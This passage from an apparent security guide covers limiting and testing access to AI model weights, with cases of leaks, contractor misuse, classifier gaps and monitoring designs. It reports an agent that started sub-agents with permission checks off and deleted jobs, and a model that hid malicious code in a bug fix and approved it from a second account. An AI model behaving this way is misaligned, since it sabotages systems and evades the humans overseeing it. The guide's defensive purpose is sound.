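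2. Add a denial to the bucket's policy for everyone except the serving role and an emergency role. The exceptions have to be part of the denial, because no other policy can override it.
3. Encrypt the bucket with its own key, and let only those two roles decrypt. Different people should manage the bucket and the key, so that a storage administrator who opens the bucket still can't read the files.
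4. Replace permanent access keys with temporary credentials, and block the creation of new keys at the level of the organisation.
5. Switch on logging of file reads, wait at least three months, and trim the roles.
6. Check the result with a policy analyser, and repeat the check before every later change.

The serving role's policy might change like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read, write or delete anything in any bucket | Read files in the R2 folder of the weights bucket |
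| Keys | Perform any operation with any key | Decrypt with the R2 key |
| Network | Connect from anywhere | Connect only from the serving network |
| Other roles | Give any role to a new server | Nothing |

Without the last line, someone who controlled the serving program could start a new server, give it an administrator's role and use that server to undo the other three restrictions.

D'Antoni and colleagues' tool makes changes of this kind automatically. In their example, a policy for teaching assistants allows every operation with a set of encryption keys from any address. The log contains only encryption and decryption, with one key and from similar addresses, so the tool limits the policy to those. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) have since proposed Restricter, a tool that uses a log to tighten each rule in a policy.

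D'Antoni and colleagues' tool avoids blocking every new file by permitting any file whose path begins the same way as those in the log. This is sensible for students' homework but risky for weights. If a role has loaded models from `weights/R1` and `weights/R2`, the shared beginning `weights/R` also covers `weights/R3`, which may be a restricted model that the role has never used. The developer should list restricted models by name and not let a tool generalise from one to another.

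### Proving what a policy allows

A developer could test the repaired bucket by sending a thousand requests that should fail, but the next one might succeed. Zelkova, an AWS tool, instead turns policies into logical formulas and gives them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The developer might ask it to find a request for which all of these hold:

- the policies allow it
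- it reads a file in the weights bucket
- it doesn't come from the serving role or the emergency role.

If the solver finds such a request, the developer has an example of the mistake. If it proves that there is none, the proof covers every possible request, including those nobody has thought of.

The same method can compare two policies by searching for a request that the new one allows and the old one refuses. D'Antoni and colleagues used an AWS checker to confirm that none of their trimmed policies allowed more than the original. This comparison is useful for any change to the bucket's policy, because an edit meant only to remove access may accidentally add some.

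Both uses require the developer to know what to ask. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* (Backes, Berrueco and colleagues) describes a method that summarises a complicated policy as a short list of who has access to a resource. AWS uses this method in its IAM Access Analyzer service. A reviewer who reads the summary may notice a forgotten partner account that nobody would have thought to ask about.

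Cedar, a policy language that AWS designed with this kind of analysis in mind, lets developers write rules for their own services. A prompt service could use it to decide which evaluators may query R2. D'Antoni and colleagues think their trimming method would also work on many Cedar policies, but they had no Cedar policies or logs to test it on. Rules containing "unless" are harder to trim, because widening the exception narrows the rule.

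These proofs cover only the policies the developer gives the solver, so the developer still has to search separately for indirect routes, such as a change to the serving program's code.

### Emergencies, drift and administrators

Trimming permissions based on a short log can break ordinary work as well as emergency repairs. When D'Antoni and colleagues used only the first tenth of one role's log, the trimmed policy allowed 62% of all the role's requests, because the role had created resources early in the period and deleted or moved them later. When they used the first half of the log, the policies for all 11 roles allowed every request. This result is reassuring about routine work, but a three-month log can miss tasks done once a year.

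They also tried adding a rule to deny operations that had gone unused for 180 days. The tool searched the operations' names for a common prefix, found none because the operations belonged to different services, and produced a rule that denied everything. Listing the operations individually fixed this. If the developer had applied the first version to a serving role, the machines could not have loaded the model, so the developer should test any new policy on a spare machine first.

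*Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) suggests slightly loosening a generated policy that proves too strict. For a weights bucket, it is safer to put the rarely used permissions in the emergency role, which requires a second person's approval and alerts the security team whenever someone assumes it. The trimming tool has to skip this role, since its permissions will nearly always look unused. The team should also rehearse using the role to check that it still works.

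Excess permissions can also return after they have been removed. Engineers add permissions to fix an urgent problem and forget to remove them. A wildcard automatically covers any operation that the provider adds later. Providers also edit their ready-made policies. In December 2021, AWS mistakenly added permission to read customers' stored files to a policy for its support service, when it had meant to allow access only to information about the files. The support service could have gained access to a customer's files without the customer changing anything. If the files were encrypted with a separate key, the service would also have needed permission to decrypt them.

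The remedy is to trim permissions repeatedly. *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion* (Moolrajani, 2023) describes a system that generates new policies every week from 90 days of activity. It also deliberately removes rarely used permissions, which keeps roles small but makes the emergency role more important. Moolrajani also split broad roles into narrower ones for each team, which in one example cut the permissions per user from 75 to 32.

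An administrator can usually undo all of this in a minute by editing the bucket's policy. An organisation-level policy can forbid such edits, even by the root user of the weights account. Few organisations use these policies to restrict where requests may come from. Datadog found that 2.3% did so with policies that limit identities and 0.4% with policies that limit resources, while 47% relied on policies on individual buckets.

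Whoever controls the management account can still remove the organisation-level policy. The developer should keep the group with that control very small, count its members among the people who can reach the weights, and require two of them to approve any change to the policy. The log of those changes should go to a separate account that no one in the group can edit.

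## Granting access to staff, contractors and outside partners

Even after a developer limits access to people who need it for their work, some of them may misuse it. Both weight leaks that RAND counted, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, began with copies that the developer had deliberately shared.

### What authorized people have taken

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to outside researchers who applied for it. Those it approved received the weights, and within about a week someone had posted them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, classifies this as an accidental exposure. That label understates Meta's part in the leak, because Meta chose to give every approved applicant a complete copy and could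 not recall any of them. Stricter screening of applicants might have lowered the odds of a leak. Keeping the weights on Meta's own machines and letting researchers work on them remotely would have prevented this one, but it would also have ruled out some experiments. Meta let almost anyone download the next version that July, so the leak may not have concerned it much.

Mistral, a French AI company, gave early customers the weights of a model. In January 2024 a compressed copy appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of one of those customers. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer identify whose copy leaked. A watermark may make the next customer more careful, but it cannot remove copies already in circulation. If Mistral had served the model from its own machines, the employee would have had no weights to post.

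Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had access to confidential documents about the chips, networks and software in its AI data centres, and stole trade secrets from them. According to the indictment, he copied text from the documents into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than a thousand files this way. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The verdict doesn't show that anyone used the files to copy a Google model, and Hurel and colleagues, writing about the indictment, found too little detail to tell.

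A thousand documents would not have triggered an egress limit designed for terabytes of weights. Google would have had a better chance of protecting the documents if each engineer could open only those for their current project, or if work laptops couldn't upload files to personal accounts.

xAI's lawsuit against a former engineer, filed in August 2025, describes something similar, but these are the company's allegations. xAI says the engineer copied confidential files about its Grok models from a work laptop to personal storage shortly before resigning to join OpenAI. If that is true, cutting off access on the day of the resignation would have come too late. An alert when someone copies an unusual number of files might have come in time.

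In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access at the US National Security Agency, copied a large number of classified documents and gave some of them to journalists. He could reach far more files than his job required him to read. The agency responded by requiring two people for some administrator actions, and announced that it would cut the number of system administrators by about 90%. Both measures would suit a developer whose storage administrators can give themselves access to the weights.

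Weights and other secrets need different protection. The weights take a long time to copy, but a description of how to train a model might fit on a few pages, and an engineer who has read it will still know it after leaving the company. The developer can't revoke that knowledge, so before sharing secrets of this kind, it has to decide who needs to know them.

### A guessed address

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to chosen organisations. Members of a private Discord channel started using it the same day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses.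 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group drew on information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

Two weeks later the group was still using the model and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration. The group reportedly described its motive as curiosity and had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

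An address like this is not a capability, because it grants no permission and anyone who knows the pattern can construct it. The group's permission probably came from the contractor's existing access to the vendor's environment. If so, anyone inside that environment could use any model they could name, which is ambient authority.

A longer address would have been harder to guess. If a developer's addresses each combine one of 20 model names, 50 version labels and 10 endings, there are 10,000 possibilities, and a program that tries ten a second would get through them in 17 minutes. A random 128-bit string has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

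Adding a string like that would turn the address into a bearer credential, which is an improvement, but it could still leak. The contractor's environment would also have kept a permission that its work presumably didn't require. It would be safer for each credential to name the models it permits, like the evaluator's macaroon, which worked for R2 but not R3. The system could then have refused the group's requests even if the group knew exactly where Mythos Preview was.

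### One flag for 50,000 people

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed a gap that affected many more people. The company collects human feedback on its models through platforms that outside vendors' workers use. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

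The cause was a single flag, meant only for internal use, that switched off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have caught, so reviewers had nothing to examine. Anthropic had left the vetting to the vendors, and conceded that many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor testing the models' safeguards (red-teaming).

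Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is reassuring about the 62. But a red-teaming job would have been ideal cover, since asking for help with weapons is part of the work. If staff drew the 30 from the 378 flagged transcripts, and 5% of the 378 contained a real attempt, the sample would miss all of them about 20% of the time. Anthropic also thought harm unlikely because most of the conversations were short. It wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely.

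Least privilege would have reduced the exposure even with the flag set wrongly. Most of the 50,000 could hold open-ended conversations with the models, but someone whose job is to choose the better of two prepared answers doesn't need to write prompts.

Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in one of these platforms to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview, again without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers distillation the most worrying use of the key, which is plausible given how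 much other companies want such a model's answers.

The stolen-key incident and the Discord group's both involved a contractor and Mythos Preview, and both date from April. However, one involved a key and the other a guessed address, and The Next Web covered both without connecting them, so it is safer to treat them as separate failures with separate repairs. Naming the permitted models in each credential would have helped in both cases, unless the stolen key was authorized for Mythos Preview.

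Exemptions can cause trouble among a company's own staff too. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

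### Granting access step by step

A developer can avoid many of these problems by deciding what each kind of work requires before anyone asks for access. Its tiers might look like this:

| Work | Access | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Rating prepared answers | A page that shows the answers | Writing prompts |
| Using the model for a project | Prompts to one named model | Other models, removal of safeguards |
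| Testing for dangerous abilities | Prompts with one named safeguard off | Internet access, other safeguards off |
| Studying the model's internals | Approved operations inside the weight enclave | Copies of the weights |
| Maintaining the enclave | One approved action at a time, with a second person | Standing access |

Suppose an outside testing firm wants to find out how much R2 could help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer could grant access as follows:

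1. Write down the task and choose the lowest tier that allows it. The firm needs answers, so it gets prompts but not weights.
2. List the people who will do the work. The firm names six testers and can't add a seventh without asking.
3. Give each tester a separate credential that names R2 and the project.
4. Leave all the safeguards on, then issue a second permission that lifts only the chemistry filter, for the two testers who need that.
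5. End everything after six weeks, and ask for a new statement of need before renewing it.

Granting access to named individuals limits how many people have it. David Lindner, a corporate security chief, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the approved companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". If 2,500 people have access and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing it on in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. For 250 people, it is about 22%. Lindner also concluded from the Discord group's success that China must already have breached the model, but offered no other evidence.

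Giving each person a separate credential lets the developer trace a leak and stop it without cutting off everyone else. If six testers at an outside firm share one key and it turns up on a resale site, the developer can't tell whose copy leaked and has to cut off all six. With separate keys, it can revoke the leaked one and ask its holder what happened. The firm should not be able to issue keys itself, because the developer's list of who has access would soon be out of date.

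Lifting a safeguard should require its own permission because people forget about exemptions. If Anthropic had required a named grant for each person who could use a model without the biological filter, somebody would have had to approve 50,000 grants and would probably have asked why so many people needed one. Logging should always stay on when a filter is switched off, because the developer will want to be able to review the questions of a tester who is allowed to ask about nerve agents.

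End dates on credentials matter most when someone makes a mistake. If a tester leaves the firm after two weeks and nobody tells the developer, the credential still stops working four weeks later. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry and regular checks for unused accounts. They make the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for those checks, which is sensible because only the evaluator knows when its staff leave.

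The developer should also consider where a partner will run the model. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. The models had internet access, and the institute had removed Mythos 5's normal safeguards. According to the blogger's commentary, models acted against real targets in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix to an open-source project, then used a second account to approve its own change.

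The institute was authorized to use the models, so stricter checks on its staff would not have helped, but cutting off internet access would have. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside evaluators of pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to use sandboxes with no internet access by default. They must also check the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the model continuously. The agent's second account also points to a risk in two-party authorization, which only works if the developer knows that the two accounts belong to two people.

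### Glasswing, Trusted Access and RUSI's scheme

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders time to fix software before attackers had a similar model. The Next Web counts 12 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, plus about 40 other organisations. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, relies more on checking users' identities. Individuals can apply, and a company can request access for a whole team. Users who pass get models that refuse fewer requests about security work.

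RUSI's scheme is a proposal for outside evaluators. Hurel and colleagues developed it with Google's support, through workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber | RUSI's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defensive security | Defensive security | Independent evaluation |
| Who gets in | Organisations Anthropic invites | People and companies OpenAI has vetted | Evaluators under an agreement with the developer |
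| Deepest access | Prompts | Prompts, with fewer refusals | Weights and training data |
| Main weakness | Many people behind each organisation | Checks who users are better than what they intend | Nobody has tested its risk ratings |

In both companies' programmes, a request to find a flaw in a web browser looks the same whether the user plans to repair the browser or attack it, and no credential can solve this problem. The developer can limit the number of requests and record them, but it still has to judge who is likely to misuse the answers.

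It can get that judgement wrong. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said that Mythos had reached a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had revoked the company's access without being threatened with export controls. The two sides disagree about how seriously Anthropic took such concerns. If the source is right, Anthropic could remove one company without affecting the others because its records distinguished between companies. But when the government ordered it in June to exclude foreign nationals, it had to cut off everyone.

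The two models covered by the order, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were versions of the same underlying model, according to Lawfare, a legal and security publication. Fable 5 was available to the public and passed sensitive questions to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards and stayed restricted. Approved customers therefore mostly receive permission to use the same model with fewer safeguards. An error in the setting that distinguishes the two versions could give the public the restricted one, just as one flag removed the filters for the vendors' workers.

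RUSI's scheme covers deeper access to the model and is more specific about risk. It uses three levels of access, which Hurel and colleagues took from earlier work by Charnock and others. At the first level, evaluators can send prompts and see answers. At the second, they may also see the probabilities the model gives to each token, or train it further on their own data. At the third, they can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data.

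Hurel and colleagues then rate each type of access against each type of risk. Some of their ratings are:

| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | High |
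| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | High |

They describe these ratings as indicative, and some would change with the details. The row for reading the internals has an odd blank under access that outlasts its purpose, because a forgotten credential that still gives read access to weights is among the worst a developer could have.

The three levels give evaluators and developers shared terms for negotiating access, but they are too coarse for issuing credentials. Level two includes both seeing token probabilities and training the model. An evaluator who needs the probabilities doesn't necessarily need to train the model, and training can remove the model's safeguards. Access to the probabilities is also a risk. Hurel and colleagues cite research by Carlini and others, who recovered part of a commercial language model just by querying it. A developer should agree on a level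 with the evaluator, then grant only the individual operations that the evaluation requires.

Their list of controls is sound and mostly familiar: hardware security keys, secure enclaves for accessing weights, session logs, personnel screening, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, recommends much the same for staff and calls for clearly scoped policies for outside testers. The two documents show broad agreement on which controls to use, but not how many developers use them.

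### How much vetting is worth

The most detailed public plan for vetting staff is in the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custodians of the weights:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reports of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
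| 4 | Interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel |
| 5 | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company rescreens people at level 1 every 18 months and people at level 5 every 13 months. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be there at all times.

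The cost depends on how many people are at each level. A company with 3,000 employees at level 1 and 60 at level 5 would have to repeat about 2,000 screenings a year at level 1 and 55 at level 5, so most of the paperwork would concern people with no access to the weights. But each custodian costs far more. Keeping two people in one secure room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time custodians, not counting cover for holidays. Reducing the number of jobs that require weight access lowers both vetting costs and risk.

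Vetting is also a weak filter when few people are dishonest. Suppose one employee in 1,000 would steal secrets, and screening flags half of those people and 5% of everyone else. In a company of 2,000, it flags about 100 honest employees and one of the two would-be thieves. The company can't fire all 101, so it has to investigate them. The figures are invented, but any test for a rare problem has this difficulty with false positives.

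The US government catalogue on which the SL5 draft builds notes that disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes, which makes personnel records useful in investigations. It also warns that using these records raises serious privacy concerns and calls for lawyers to be involved. AI companies have a particular reason to be careful, because an employee who keeps objecting that a model is unsafe may look disgruntled in a personnel file. If a company treats such objections as a warning sign, employees will raise fewer of them.

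Foreign intelligence services are the hardest case. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and think companies may need government help to reach level 5. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly concludes that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that US agencies share unclassified information about how foreign states target AI companies' staff. This would probably help security teams more than additional paperwork, because they would know what to look for.

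These limits matter because the technical controls also fall short against sophisticated insiders. In August, Anthropic still excluded such insiders from the threats it promised to stop, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them or the best-equipped states. Its ten listed controls include two-party approval for access to the weights and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It redacted the caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't judge how much it relies on vetting.

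Vetting outside evaluators as strictly as custodians would usually do more harm than good. The UK government found in 2025 that evaluators already struggle to get the information they need, partly because of developers' security concerns. A year of background checks would be impractical for a small research group with a six-week project. Outsiders also find things that developers miss. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's report that the AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

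How thoroughly a person is vetted should depend on what they could take. A tester who can only send a limited number of prompts, all of them logged, can do limited damage, so an identity check and a declaration of interests may be enough. Anyone who can read weights needs full vetting, whoever employs them. Because developers have a stake in who judges their models, a government institute could do the vetting and tell the developer only whether a tester has passed. This would make it harder for the developer to turn someone away for having criticised the company.

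## Testing the design

The design includes an inventory, narrow credentials, an enclave and trimmed permissions. A reviewer, such as an internal auditor or an outside firm, has to find out whether they work. It helps to start with six numbers and then attack the system to check whether the numbers are accurate.

### Six numbers to ask for

| Measure | A good answer | An answer to distrust |
|---|---|---|
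| Principals with reach | A dated list of people and programs, including indirect routes | The length of the weights file's access list |
| Standing access | Person-hours a week, close to the hours of work that needed access | "We review access regularly" |
| Oldest live credential | The age of the single oldest one, and its purpose | An average age |
| Time to revoke | A measured time until the slowest server refuses | The expiry time in the settings |
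| Traffic covered by logs | Logged tokens as a share of a separate count of tokens generated | "All production traffic" |
| Open exceptions | A list with an owner, a reason and an end date for each | None |

A large company that reports no exceptions probably isn't recording them. The number of principals can also be misleading, because 20 engineers who share an account count as one principal. The reviewer should ask how many people use each account.

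Twelve people who can read the weights at any time have 2,016 person-hours of access a week (12 × 168). If each instead requests access for two hours a week, the total falls to 24. Someone who takes over one of their accounts at a random moment then has about a 1% chance of finding access already open.

The average age of credentials can be low even when one is very old. If 999 credentials are an hour old and one is five years old, the average is under two days, but the oldest may be the one exposed in someone's published code.

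The reviewer should ask what share of traffic the developer logs, what share a program screens and what share a person reads. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* gives unusually specific figures for its employees' use of Claude Code, an AI coding agent. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. That model raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts.

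A supervising model that runs on a random 10% of an agent's actions sees more than 10% of them, because it rereads the agent's earlier actions each time it runs. It has a 10% chance of seeing a harmful command at the very end of a task, but a 90% chance if the agent takes 21 more actions afterward.

### Four trial attacks

A planted-file trial tests whether anyone notices data leaving. The reviewer fills a file with random numbers, stores it beside the weights with the same permissions, and asks a test team to get it out of the company. The file should be as large as the smallest copy of the weights that would be useful to a thief. The team tries the serving program's connection, backups and crash reports, at high and low speeds, and records how much data left before somebody stopped it.

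If the team gets the file out, at least one route is open. Failing to get it out is weaker evidence that every route is closed. If 14% of the possible routes are open and the team tries 20 at random, it will miss all the open ones about 5% of the time. A real attacker may also know of routes that the team has never considered.

The trial should continue until a person responds to the alarm, because testing only part of an alarm system can make it look more effective than it is. In one early evaluation, Anthropic's supervising model caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks, but the company didn't evaluate the filter that removes false alarms. If that filter discarded half of the attacks the model caught, staff would be alerted to only about 45% of all the attacks.

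In a revocation drill, the reviewer creates a test credential, passes narrower copies to several programs, and has them all send a request every second through every region and cloud partner. Someone then reports the credential stolen, preferably on a weekend night. The reviewer records how long staff take to decide to revoke it and when the last request succeeds. A drill can't show how long a real theft would go unnoticed, or find a credential missing from the developer's records.

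The reviewer simulates a stolen contractor account by giving a tester a real contractor's password and login tokens, with the vendor's consent. The tester first tries them on an unapproved laptop outside the company's network. Two of the controls Anthropic lists should keep the tester from reaching weights this way, because only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and sensitive resources block requests from outside the company's network.

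The tester then repeats the attempt on the contractor's own machine, a case that is harder to defend against. They try to request other models by name, look for keys, and ask a question that the filters should block. That question would probably have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's vendor platforms within minutes. The simulation can't show whether an honest-looking contractor would misuse access that the job requires, and the result applies to only one vendor.

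In the last trial, a tester gets the account of a newly hired engineer and two weeks to reach a marker file that only the serving program should be able to read. The file stands in for the weights, so nobody has to copy real ones. Reaching it proves that a route exists. A tester who fails may have missed a route, so the developer still needs the search for indirect routes and a policy analyser.

The tester should also ask colleagues to approve changes with plausible but false descriptions. Anthropic found that employees' reviews of Claude Code's commands appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost every command they see is harmless. People who approve access requests have the same problem. If they accept one false request in five, an attacker who can make five separate requests has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. Mixing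 false requests with real ones throughout the year would measure how often approvers accept them and give approvers a reason to read carefully.

### Emergency access

When the approval system breaks down, engineers need another way to access and repair the machines that run the model. This emergency access can't depend on the usual login service, which may be what has failed. A developer could lock two hardware keys in separate safes, held by different people, and require both keys to use one emergency role.

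The role should expire after a few hours, and the system that holds the weights should enforce the expiry. Renewing the role should require both keys again and a new reason. Opening the role should alert people outside the engineering team, and nobody using the role should be able to silence the alert.

Expiry of emergency access doesn't undo everything an engineer did with it. They may have created an account, loosened a policy or saved a copy of the weights somewhere convenient. The security team should compare permissions and stored files from before and after the emergency, and undo any change that nobody can justify. It should also replace the keys, in case someone copied them.

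If engineers open the emergency role for four hours every week, they have 208 hours of access a year that nobody counts as standing access. The usual cause is a routine task that the normal permissions don't allow. Creating a narrow permission for that task works better than telling people to use the emergency role less. A reviewer can test the role by trying to open it without triggering an alert, then trying to use it after access has expired.

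### A short assessment

Suppose the developer with 70 people who could reach the weights has made its repairs. It says that nobody can now reach them alone, that it can revoke any credential within 60 seconds, and that it logs all traffic. A reviewer tests each claim:

| Claim | What the reviewer found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation within 60 seconds | The last request succeeded after 14 seconds on the developer's servers and 48 at a cloud partner | Pass |
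| Nobody can reach the weights alone | 22 engineers can, through a settings file | **Failure** |
| Logs cover all traffic | The logs contain 9.7 billion of the day's 10 billion tokens | Unclear |

The design failed the trial with an engineer's account. Changes to the serving program's code needed a second approval, as the developer had said, but changes to the file that sets where the program writes its results did not. The tester edited that file and received the marker. If each person has the 2% yearly chance of compromise used earlier, the chance that at least one of 22 people is compromised in a year is 36%. That is better than the original 76%, but the developer had claimed that no single compromise would be enough. The developer should require a second approval for changes to the settings file and repeat the trial.

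The result for the logs is unclear. The developer says the missing 300 million tokens came from automatic health checks, which is plausible, but it has no record to confirm this. At four bytes each, they amount to 1.2 gigabytes a day, so a thief would need more than two years to send a terabyte of weights this way. The gap is much more serious for misuse of the model, because 300 million tokens are enough for 150,000 answers of 2,000 tokens. The developer should label its health checks and count again in a month.

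The reviewer shouldn't combine these results into a score. An attacker needs only the settings file, and the fast revocation doesn't protect it.

### Who requires these checks

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though they may choose other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Each company that signs the code sets a "Security Goal", and the protections it needs depend on that goal, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

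The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has four requirements for insider threats, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals: background checks, training in how to spot such threats, sandboxes around models, and checks for tampering with training data. The background checks cover staff and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or "might reasonably obtain" it. The code also calls for regular independent security reviews. Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

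The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) expects that companies will often need "at least the state of the art". This standard is hard to apply to access control while companies keep their figures secret, because outsiders cannot tell whether revoking access in 60 seconds is excellent or ordinary.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026, *Regulating AI Agents*) doubt that governments have enough expertise, and warn that the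 Act's reliance on industry self-regulation could weaken its limits on AI agents.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of the most powerful models. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who knows about an unreviewed settings file may be more useful to the office than another written answer from the company. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

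California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to promise little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California and the EU, says that when access to weights is granted through interfaces, this "may be monitored and logged", so OpenAI could stop logging these grants without clearly breaking its promise.

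Other parts of the framework are firmer. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, approval by multiple people and detailed logs, and restricts outgoing data by default when it runs models. It also commits to reassessing the framework at least once a year. Outside checks include attempted break-ins, certification under the ISO 27001 security management standard, and SOC 2 Type II audits, which examine whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time.

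These audits are useful, but a developer can pass one and still give too many people access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to ask whether there are controls for model access. The developer in the example could truthfully answer yes, and the auditor might never learn about the 22 engineers.

### The auditors promised to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees everyone else. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

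The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to hire the auditors and form the internal teams by December 31. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of December 6, the auditors had no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract, long before any testing takes place.

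The auditors might not examine access to the weights. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the auditors will "monitor model safety". The controls it describes concern what models do, such as getting into computer systems unexpectedly. An auditor could check those controls thoroughly without asking who can copy the model. Anyone relying on an audit should ask what it covered, whether the auditor could choose its own tests, and whether the auditor saw the list of exceptions.

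### Judging companies from outside

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by copying one another.

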